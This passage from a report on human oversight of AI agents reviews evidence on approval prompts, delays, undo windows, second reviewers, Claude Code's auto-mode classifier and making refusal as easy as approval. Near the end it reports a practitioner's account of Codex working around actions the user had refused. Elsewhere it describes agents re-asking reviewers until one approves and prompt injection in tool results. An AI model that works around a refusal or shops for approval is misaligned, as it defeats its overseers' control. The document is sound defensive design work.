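| Right to undo | The user can reverse the action for 30 days | Mistakes that only the result reveals | The harm is permanent |

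Despite its name, Gmail's "Undo Send" is a short delay in execution. It holds an email for up to 30 seconds before sending it and doesn't recall email that has already been sent.

A short lock delays only the fastest clicks. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds even with the most basic prompt, so a five-second lock would not have slowed a typical decision. People at work may click much faster, but they could learn to wait out the lock without reading, as they learn to ignore security warnings.

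### Thinking before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick judgement and push people to reason. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on decisions made with AI advice.

They recruited 260 people in the United States through the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. The researchers analysed the results of 199 participants. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't in the picture.

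A simulated AI found the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the second highest. The experiment compared six conditions:

- No AI: people saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestions appeared at once, with the estimated carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour.
- Uncertainty: the same display also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure.
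- On demand: people had to click a button to see the suggestions and explanation.
- Update: people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestions and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three are the forcing designs. Each participant answered 12 scored questions in each of two randomly chosen conditions. Some conditions belonged to a separate exploratory part of the study. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

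| Type of help | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable | 42% |
| Explanation or uncertainty | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on the same questions. The designs also didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because they made people more sceptical of good advice too. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing design and 72% without one.

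For the complete decision, which also required the best replacement, the reduction in overreliance was smaller and not statistically significant (from 30% to 26%).

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the explanation and uncertainty displays. The experiment therefore can't show that the 30-second wait works on its own, or that judging first works better than waiting.

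It also provides little evidence about locking an "Approve" button. People in the wait condition could study the meal before they saw any advice, whereas a reviewer waiting for a button to unlock can already see the agent's proposal. The closest equivalent would be to ask the reviewer what the auditor should receive, and only then show that the agent wants to send report.csv. If the reviewer answers "totals only", the software can show that answer next to the file's contents.

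Reviewers have to be able to see their earlier judgements when they decide. In Yan's experiment, people often approved types of actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

### Who benefits, and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. They conclude that people who scored higher benefited more from forcing designs, and warn that these designs could widen differences in performance.

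The evidence that forcing designs help higher-scoring people more is mixed. When the AI was wrong, these designs raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring group and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring group. The groups differed more clearly in how many people got the complete decision right, which rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring group and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring group. Of these last two increases, only the higher-scoring group's was statistically significant, but the groups were tested separately, so this doesn't establish that the effects differ.

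On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference was not significant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the interventions, according to Buçinca, and two other results do show this dislike. People handled wrong suggestions best when using designs they trusted and preferred less, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking clearly preferred the simpler displays.

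Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the same article, expects professionals to accept such friction in high-stakes work and consumers to abandon products that impose it. This is an opinion, but it matters for agents because frustrated users can often switch the prompts off, and a design that prevents a quarter of bad approvals would then lose that benefit.

### Mixed results in later tests

Swaroop and colleagues' medicine game gives some support for having people answer before they see a recommendation. People followed fewer wrong or second-best recommendations when they answered first, and the difference was larger when they were timed, so answering first may matter most when people are in a hurry.

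*AI Watchdog* cites a less encouraging study, in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they worked especially poorly among people with a low need for cognition.

Withholding information to make people think can also be worse than showing it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, and least when they saw a full one. This fits the maze experiments, where people caught mistakes that an explanation made easy to see. Hiding half of the agent's log would therefore be a poor way to make reviewers concentrate.

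The test closest to reviewing an agent's plan comes from Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft generated by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, participants saw one of four designs:

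- No question: they clicked "Proceed".
- Assumptions: they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- What if: they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both: they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

People who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but no question design differed significantly from asking no question. Users found the what-if question more helpful, so their impressions are a poor guide to which question to ask.

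The paper's adjusted analysis contradicts its raw results. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high for people asked the assumptions question as for people asked no question. The ranking of easy and hard tasks is also reversed, so the analysis may have coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. If so, the assumptions question would roughly double the odds of an accurate judgement. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve the contradiction, the study is weak evidence either way.

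### What people read into a slow answer

Slowing an AI system gives people time to form their own view. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) varied an algorithm's speed while people made simple visual judgements. With the slower algorithm, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. This is better than general caution, which would make people reject more of both.

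In interviews, people said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own method of estimating with the algorithm's. They could do this because they could see the task while they waited. A reviewer waiting for an agent to finish a long job usually has no proposed action to judge yet, and may switch to another window.

A delay can also change how careful the AI system appears. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began. The length of the delay did not change how people worked with the system, measured by behaviour such as writing prompts and copying text. But people who waited two seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay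 as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although the researchers had added it.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) concludes that slow predictions reduce trust in algorithms but not in people. It is based on nine studies with 1,928 participants, described in Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*. Its explanation is that people think predictions are easy for algorithms, so they don't take extra effort as a sign of quality. People may expect a language model to need time to write or give advice, which would explain the opposite result in the newer experiment.

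On an approval prompt, a pause labelled "The agent is checking this payment" could therefore reassure the reviewer without making the payment any safer. The label "Check the account number before approving" gives the reviewer something to do and makes no claim about the agent.

### Reviewers who had to find their own evidence

An experiment at the language-learning company Duolingo changed reviewers' instructions without adding a delay. Lee (2026) describes it in the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*. Lee works on security for Duolingo's English test, so this is the company's own account.

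The test takes place online, and human proctors review recordings together with alerts from AI systems that look for cheating. One system flags typing that looks like copying a text instead of composing one. The researchers attached false copying alerts to past sessions in which nobody had cheated, then gave those sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors normally scored above 90% on accuracy checks, but they upheld half of the false alerts. None of these decisions affected the test takers.

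Duolingo then changed the proctors' guidelines to describe alerts as preliminary, give proctors the final decision and require independent evidence from the video before they upheld an alert. The interface and the detection model stayed the same. Proctors rejected 71% of false alerts under the new guidelines, up from 50%, and 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%.

If we treat upholding an alert as approving a request, sensitivity (d') rises from about 1.3 to 1.7 and response bias (c) falls from about 0.7 to 0.3. Proctors became more cautious about upholding alerts, but they also got better at telling false alerts from genuine ones. If their sensitivity had not changed, the same increase in wrongly rejected genuine alerts would have led them to reject only about 59% of false ones.

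Duolingo ran the two studies one after the other and did not randomly assign proctors to guidelines, so experience or other changes at work could explain part of the improvement. The proctors were also trained professionals with a video to check. Still, the result suggests that specifically demanding evidence from reviewers can improve their decisions more than telling them to take their time.

An agent's approval prompt could require something similar for consequential actions. Before approving the $10,000 payment, the reviewer might have to match the bank account to an earlier invoice or a contract. If the account number appears only in the message where the agent found it, the reviewer has no independent evidence and shouldn't approve the payment yet.

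### Cancellation rights and delayed deletion

Longer delays are common outside AI. Some consumer laws, for example, let buyers reconsider a purchase after the seller has gone. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales.

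People may rarely use their right to cancel during a cooling-off period. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the legal scholar Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers, who reported that few buyers cancelled. Buyers may not have known about the right, may have forgotten it, or may not have wanted the trouble of returning things. A buyer who already has the goods may also see cancelling as a loss.

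But few cancellations can also mean that few people regret their purchases. If one buyer in 100 made a mistake, a cancellation rate of 1% could mean that the right to cancel worked perfectly. Like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code, the overall rate doesn't show whether people caught their mistakes. A better measure would be the share of regretted purchases that people cancel.

Payment delays can be more selective. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which also give them a reason to investigate and contact the customer. Judging how well the holds work would require comparing the fraudulent payments they stop with the legitimate payments they delay, and the law's existence doesn't show either.

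Delayed deletion is also widespread. Facebook gives users 30 days to cancel an account deletion, which protects someone who changes their mind or discovers that an intruder made the request. Amazon Web Services waits 7 to 30 days before deleting an encryption key from its key management service, because deleting a key can make data permanently unreadable.

Unlike a simple countdown, the waiting period before a key is deleted also disables the key, so software that still depends on it may fail while an administrator can still restore the key. Administrators can also set an alarm for attempts to use it. The delay therefore works as a reversible trial of the deletion and can reveal dependencies that nobody knew about when they requested it. The trial could still miss a business need for the key that arises only once a year.

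These examples establish that companies and lawmakers have adopted delays, not that the delays prevent many mistakes.

### A payment held for 24 hours

Suppose a user approves the $10,000 payment at 5 p.m. on Monday, and the system holds it until 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The user can cancel during those 24 hours without having to recover any money, but whether they do depends on what happens in that time.

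The system should notify the person who approved the payment and the account owner, if that is someone else. The first message should give the release time and a way to cancel. A reminder on Tuesday afternoon would give people another chance to review the payment when they are likely to be awake and at work. Both messages should go through a channel the agent can't control, such as the bank's app, because an agent with access to the user's email could archive the warning.

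The hold covers only the payment. If the agent has already told the supplier that the money is on its way, the user can send a correction but can't take the message back. If the agent has marked the invoice as paid, another system may act on that record. Steps that depend on the payment must therefore wait too. Before releasing the money, software should check that the amount and bank account still match the ones the user approved.

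A day's delay can also do harm. Wages may arrive late, a supplier may charge a fee or a shipment may miss its departure. Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how often a second look catches a mistake and how much harm the delay does.

Suppose two of 1,000 approved payments are wrong and each would lose $10,000. If a second look catches 30% of such mistakes, holding every payment for one saves an average of $6,000. But if 50 of the payments are urgent and delaying each one costs $200, the hold costs $10,000, which is more than it saves.

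Now suppose the system holds only payments to bank accounts the user has never paid before. There are 100 of these, including the two wrong payments and five urgent ones. The hold still saves $6,000 on average but costs only $1,000. It would be worthwhile as long as the second look caught more than 5% of the mistakes.

Users need a way to release urgent payments early, but the agent shouldn't decide which ones qualify, because a planted instruction could cause it to label a fraudulent invoice urgent. The user could instead confirm the bank account by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract, which takes minutes and provides better evidence than waiting a day.

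### When waiting changes nothing

If nobody looks at the payment in the example again, the hold only delays it from Monday to Tuesday. A hold that ends in payment unless someone objects treats silence as consent, so it offers no protection if the user forgets about it.

Asking for a second approval would make the reviewer respond again, but they may give the same answer. A reviewer who was tired on Monday may notice a wrong account number on Tuesday, but one who approved because the prompt hid where the number came from will see the same prompt again. People may also stand by their first answer, as they generally did in Cao and colleagues' experiment when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice.

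The reminder should therefore show what has changed or what nobody has checked, such as "The supplier has not confirmed this new account". It could also prompt the reviewer to find the account number in an independent record, as Duolingo asked its proctors to look for evidence in the video. Someone else could take the fresh look, as long as they judge independently of the first reviewer.

A hold or an undo button might make the first decision worse, because a reviewer who expects a second chance has less reason to be careful. If reviewers approved 40% of unsafe actions when approval was final but 50% when they could cancel later, they would have to cancel one in five of those approvals to get back to 40%. None of the experiments above tested whether reviewers become less careful, so a company that adds a hold should measure first approvals as well as cancellations.

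The length of an undo window should depend on when a mistake is likely to be noticed. A user may notice a missing file the same afternoon, so a 24-hour window would help. A duplicate payment might not be noticed until someone reconciles the accounts at the end of the month, after that window has closed. No window is long enough for an email that has been delivered to an auditor, because the auditor may already have read it.

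## When does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A second reviewer adds safety only by stopping bad requests that the first one approved. In one breast cancer screening programme, second readers who couldn't see the first reader's decision raised the number of cancers found by 13%. But when two people monitored the same automated system, they sometimes did no better than one person. Mandatory double-checks of medicines in a children's hospital also had no clear benefit.

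### What makes a review independent

Suppose one reviewer has approved the agent's $10,000 payment to a supplier, and the system passes it to a colleague. The colleague's review is independent if it meets four conditions:

- Separate evidence: they compare the bank account with an old contract or invoice, not just with what the agent put on the prompt.
- No sight of the first decision: they decide before learning what the first reviewer answered.
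- No stake in approval: they don't need the payment to go out to finish their own work, and they don't report to someone who does.
- Power to stop the action: the money stays where it is if they refuse, even though the first reviewer approved.

A countersignature may meet only the last condition. The colleague sees "Approved by Maria" above a second "Approve" button and clicks it. This still helps, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice, but the second click doesn't show that the colleague checked anything.

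Hospitals have the same problem. In the children's units described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two nurses had to sign for medicines, but the second usually relied on what the first told them, which the researchers call "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

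*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. For the payment, the second reviewer would use the contract and the user's request to work out who should receive how much, and then open the agent's proposal.

### How often both reviewers miss the same request

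Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of unsafe requests, and an action runs only if both approve it. Score a reviewer 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch. The scores then have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If J is the share of unsafe requests that both reviewers miss, the correlation between their scores is

r = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

J = p² + r × p(1 − p)

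The table shows the result for reviewers who each miss 30% of unsafe requests.

| Correlation | Both reviewers miss | Only the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 (always the same mistakes) | 30% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses halves the benefit of the second review. A second reviewer who misses 30% of unsafe requests overall then misses 65% of the unsafe requests that the first reviewer missed.

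Reviewers can make correlated mistakes without talking to each other. Suppose the screen hides the decisive fact in 40 of 100 unsafe requests, and each of two reviewers misses 28 of those 40 but only two of the other 60, for a total of 30 each. If they work separately, they will both miss the same 20 or so requests on average, a correlation of about 0.5. In nearly all of those requests, the screen hid the decisive fact.

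A shared explanation has a similar effect. Both reviewers are more likely to approve a bad payment if the agent justifies it convincingly. Hiding the first reviewer's decision doesn't solve this, because both people still read the same misleading text, so the second reviewer needs another source of information.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are as careful in pairs as they are alone, which isn't always true.

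### Two people watching the same machine

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the experiment in detail. On a simulated flight, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and points on a map. They knew the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

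On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. Following a wrong instruction is more like approving an unsafe action than missing an event is. If two people each independently followed 54% of the wrong instructions, and either could stop the response, together they would follow only about 29%.

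The two members of each pair were far from independent. Both looked at the same screen, only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had to solve multiplication problems. The result is a reason for caution about adding a busy colleague to the same display, but it doesn't show that independent review fails.

Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Participants whose training explained the typical errors followed fewer wrong instructions than those given ordinary training (2.59 compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

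People may also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other work. People who had a partner and expected only the team's results to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, two such partners did no better than one person.

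When team members expected feedback on their own performance, teamwork no longer reduced their effort. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and teams found more failures than individuals. An organisation that uses two reviewers should therefore measure what each one catches, not just whether the pair approved the right actions.

Two reviewers can catch less than one if each makes less effort because the other is also checking, and they tend to miss the same requests. Suppose a person catches 70% of unsafe requests alone but 25% fewer, or 52.5%, when paired. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, about 23% of unsafe requests would get past both, compared with 30% for one person working alone. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, 35% would get past both.

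People don't always put in less effort when they review one after the other. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find the letter E in blurred images that resembled mammograms. One image in ten contained a target. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone, as first inspectors or as second inspectors, and nobody saw anyone else's marks. Team members searched for as long as people working alone. Individuals found 40% of the targets and teams found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate.

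In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the task, the marks stopped, as if a reliable partner had become tired. Teams still found 67% of the targets in that quarter, while individuals found 36%.

The second result comes from a mild test of visible decisions. A script produced the marks, and Cymek formed the teams afterwards by combining the results of people who had never exchanged results. Second inspectors also had no other tasks. In earlier research that Cymek reviews, people who had several tasks at once checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results.

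Two reviewers can also lose their independence by discussing a case too soon. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both kinds of checking were more accurate when people only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. This favours giving a second reviewer a specific comparison, such as one account number against another.

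### Why most double-checks of medicines aren't independent

The largest body of evidence from ordinary work comes from hospitals. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that checks by two people lead to fewer errors than checks by one. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only whether staff double-checked as required. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from checks where the first nurse's information could influence the second nurse.

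*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) made that distinction. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What happened when a double-check was mandatory | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Check influenced by the first nurse | 3,296 | 92.5% |
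| Incomplete or no check | 231 | 6.5% |

Double-checking had no clear association with errors, although a hospital that counted signatures would have concluded that its nurses followed the policy almost perfectly. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. With only 36 independent checks, the study can't show whether independence would have helped.

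The results were better when nurses chose to double-check. They did so for 416 of the 1,577 doses for which it was optional, and the odds of an error were 29% lower (interval 5% to 46%). Nurses may pay more attention to a check they think is necessary. But the study was observational, so the nurses who asked for a second check may already have been more careful.

Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

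### When a second reading did find more

Second reviewers have had clearer success in mammography. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screening mammograms, each read by two people. The second reader did not know the first one's decision, and either reader could have the woman called back for more tests.

| Result | First reader alone | After the second reader |
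|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 2,928 (3.0%) | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women | 24.4 | 28.7 |

The second readers found 82 more cancers, but they also called back 530 women who turned out not to have cancer, between six and seven for every extra cancer. Calling a woman back is like refusing an agent's request, because it stops the routine outcome until someone looks more closely. A second reviewer who could refuse an agent's requests would probably also stop more actions that were acceptable.

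Both readers looked at the same mammograms, but the second reading could still help because the images contain the evidence itself, and one trained person may notice a shadow that another overlooked. A second reviewer has no such evidence to examine when an approval prompt shows only "Send report.csv".

The effect of hiding the first decision from the second reader is less certain. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed screening results for 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, the second reader called back about 2.3% of those women whether or not they could see the decision.

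This is somewhat reassuring for agent approvals, where the usual danger is that a second reviewer sees a yes and agrees. A routine yes may have little influence on the second reviewer because it is routine, both in screening and among Claude Code's users, who approve 93% of prompts. But Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which readers found 83% of cancers when they couldn't see each other's decisions and 76% when they could. The English study found no clear difference in cancers detected, and its comparison is uncertain because screening centres also differed in other ways. Hiding the first decision costs a software company almost nothing, so modest evidence is enough to recommend it.

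### An automated reviewer that doesn't read the agent's reasons

A second reviewer can also be software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a language model) allows or blocks actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results that tools return. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip this check.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that claims such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding both kinds of text made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Withholding the user's messages along with the prose and tool results made it block actions that users had plainly asked for.

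This design gives the classifier much of the independence that human reviewers often lack, but it also removes useful evidence. In the auditor case, the classifier would have the instruction "summary totals only" and the command that sends report.csv, but it couldn't read the rows in the file. It would have to infer the violation from the commands the agent used to create the file. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap when the agent cancels a job the user never named, because the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

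The classifier uses a fast filter to flag anything suspicious, then a slower stage that reasons about what the filter flagged. The results come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
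| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the slower stage increased the misses because the system blocks an action only if both stages object. With two human reviewers, misses fall only if one objection is enough to block an action. A company that blocks an action only when both reviewers refuse it would wrongly refuse fewer actions but let more unsafe ones run.

The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. It also tuned the fast filter on the same actions, so the results may look better than they would on new cases. Anthropic employees' work may also differ from other people's.

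In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. A tired human reviewer could easily make the same mistake, so combining a person with the classifier may help least when the user's instructions are vague.

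In Anthropic's seeded test, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). As a rough estimate, if every command had to pass both and their mistakes were independent, about 9.5% of dangerous commands would run, compared with 11% under auto mode alone. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds little to a good automated check, even if the two make independent mistakes.

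Knowing that a machine has already checked may also make people less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people inspected boards for defects either alone or with a robot. Those working alone found an average of 4.2 of five defects and those working with the robot found 3.3, according to Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). Sending people only the actions that need their judgement, with evidence the classifier didn't have, would be better than asking them to repeat the classifier's work. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

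### When reviewers disagree

A refusal gives little protection if the agent can keep asking new reviewers until one approves. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of approving an unsafe payment. The chance that at least one approves it is 66% after three requests and 83% after five. Independence between reviewers normally protects the user, but here each new reviewer gives the agent another chance at a mistaken approval.

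One refusal should therefore block the action until the disagreement is settled, even if another reviewer later says yes. Someone with the authority to settle it should look at the evidence and both reviewers' reasons. English screening centres already work this way. Of the 46 centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 13 asked a third reader to resolve disagreements and 33 left them to a group. If nobody can settle a disagreement about a payment, the payment shouldn't be made.

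The refusal also has to cover the action's effect, not just its wording. Otherwise, the agent could rename report.csv or split the $10,000 into two payments of $5,000 and ask again. Software can compare the recipient, data and total amount with those in previously refused requests. If the agent proposes something different, such as sending only totals, the new request should show what changed and go back to the person who refused.

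Auto mode is looser. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available. This keeps long tasks moving when the classifier is wrong, but an agent can make many attempts before a person finds out. The prompt to the user should list the blocked actions and the reasons so that it doesn't look like a routine request.

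### Which actions justify the cost

In the previous section's example, two of 1,000 approved payments were wrong, each would lose $10,000, and both were among the 100 payments to new accounts. Suppose a second review takes $10 worth of someone's time, and the second reviewer wrongly stops 10% of acceptable payments at a cost of $50 each. If both reviewers miss 30% of wrong payments, the savings depend on how independent they are:

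| Payments that get a second review | Cost | Saved if independent | Saved if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | About $15,000 | $14,000 | $7,000 |
| 100 to new accounts | About $1,500 | $14,000 | $7,000 |

Reviewing every payment twice costs more than it saves, even if the reviewers are fully independent. Reviewing only payments to new accounts twice is worthwhile at either level of correlation between the reviewers' decisions. A second reviewer who always copies the first decision would save nothing in either case.

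A second review is most justified when a mistake could cause a large loss that nobody can reverse. It makes sense for paying new accounts, deleting data that has no backup, publishing private records and changing who can access a company's systems. European law already requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications. A file edit that the user can undo in a minute doesn't justify a second reviewer's time.

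People who use an agent on their own may have no colleague to ask, but a narrow automated check can still give them separate evidence. For example, software can compare the account number on a payment with the supplier's earlier invoices and stop the payment if the account is unfamiliar. It can't judge whether the payment is a good idea, but it doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

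## What makes refusal as available as approval, and how can that be tested?

A reviewer who doubts an action needs a workable way to refuse it. Even with equally large buttons, refusing is harder than approving if it abandons the whole task, annoys a manager or brings the same request back a minute later. Privacy laws in Europe and California already require some companies to make "no" as easy as "yes", but those laws protect consumers who share their data. The European rules for people who oversee AI systems set no such standard, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

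### Six measures of equal availability

Refusal is as available as approval if the two answers match on six measures:

| Measure | The answers match if | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Both are on the first screen, with the same size and contrast | "Refuse" appears only after scrolling |
| Steps | Both take the same number of clicks or keystrokes | Enter approves, but refusing means opening a menu |
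| Time | Both take effect equally fast | Refusing leads to a 20-second "Cancelling" screen |
| Wording | Each label describes what will happen | "Continue" and "Abandon task" |
| Reasons | Both answers need a reason, or neither does | Only a refusal opens a text box |
| Consequences | Refusing stops the action and nothing else, and doesn't count against the reviewer | Refusing ends the session |

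The two answers can't have identical consequences, because approving deletes a file and refusing keeps it. But refusal is less available than approval if it burdens the reviewer in ways unrelated to the file.

Requiring a reason for each refusal is harder to judge, because an explanation can help the agent do better next time. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that operators may have to explain why they rejected a system's output. If approvals need no explanation, this requirement makes refusing more work than approving. A prompt could instead offer optional one-click reasons after a refusal, such as "Wrong records" or "Not part of the task".

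### Why equal buttons can still favour approval

The earlier rule for when to refuse, h > B / (B + L), assumed that refusing costs nothing. Here h is the chance that the action is unsafe, B is the benefit if an acceptable action runs, and L is the loss if an unsafe one does. If refusing has a cost, R, the reviewer should refuse when

h > (B + R) / (B + L)

The payment in the earlier example saved $50 if it was right and lost $10,000 if it was wrong, so refusing made sense when the chance of error was above about 0.5%. If refusing also ends a task with $500 worth of work left, that threshold rises to about 5.5%. A reviewer who sees a 3% chance of error should refuse in the first case and approve in the second, although the payment and the buttons are the same.

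An employee may face a worse trade-off, because the company bears most of the loss from a wrong approval while the employee bears the consequences of refusing. If refusing harms the employee more than a wrong approval does, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, so no amount of suspicion would make refusing worthwhile for them personally.

The EDPS describes two public systems in which management discouraged refusal. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the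 demands without proper review.

These accounts are short and secondhand. The Polish advisers were also overworked and undertrained, so the cases can't show how much harm the managers' pressure did on its own. They do show that people with a formal power to refuse may rarely use it, which a test of the screen alone would miss.

Pressure from an employer can be implicit. The EDPS also cites a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests.

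### What agents do after a refusal

Refusing also achieves little if the agent finds another way to do the same thing. This happened to one of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, who was using Codex to track down a bug. Codex was set to ask before acting, and the practitioner refused several of its requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do", the practitioner said.

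This is one person's recollection, and the researchers had no log to compare it with. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected the refusals. The follow-up survey of 115 people doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers dropped a question about unexpected behaviour after testers found its answer choices too restrictive.

Users often want an agent to carry on after a refusal. If it can finish the job without opening a file of passwords, it should. But a user who says no may be rejecting either a single action ("don't read my passwords file") or a whole approach ("don't do anything that requires my password"). The study recommends letting users say which they mean.

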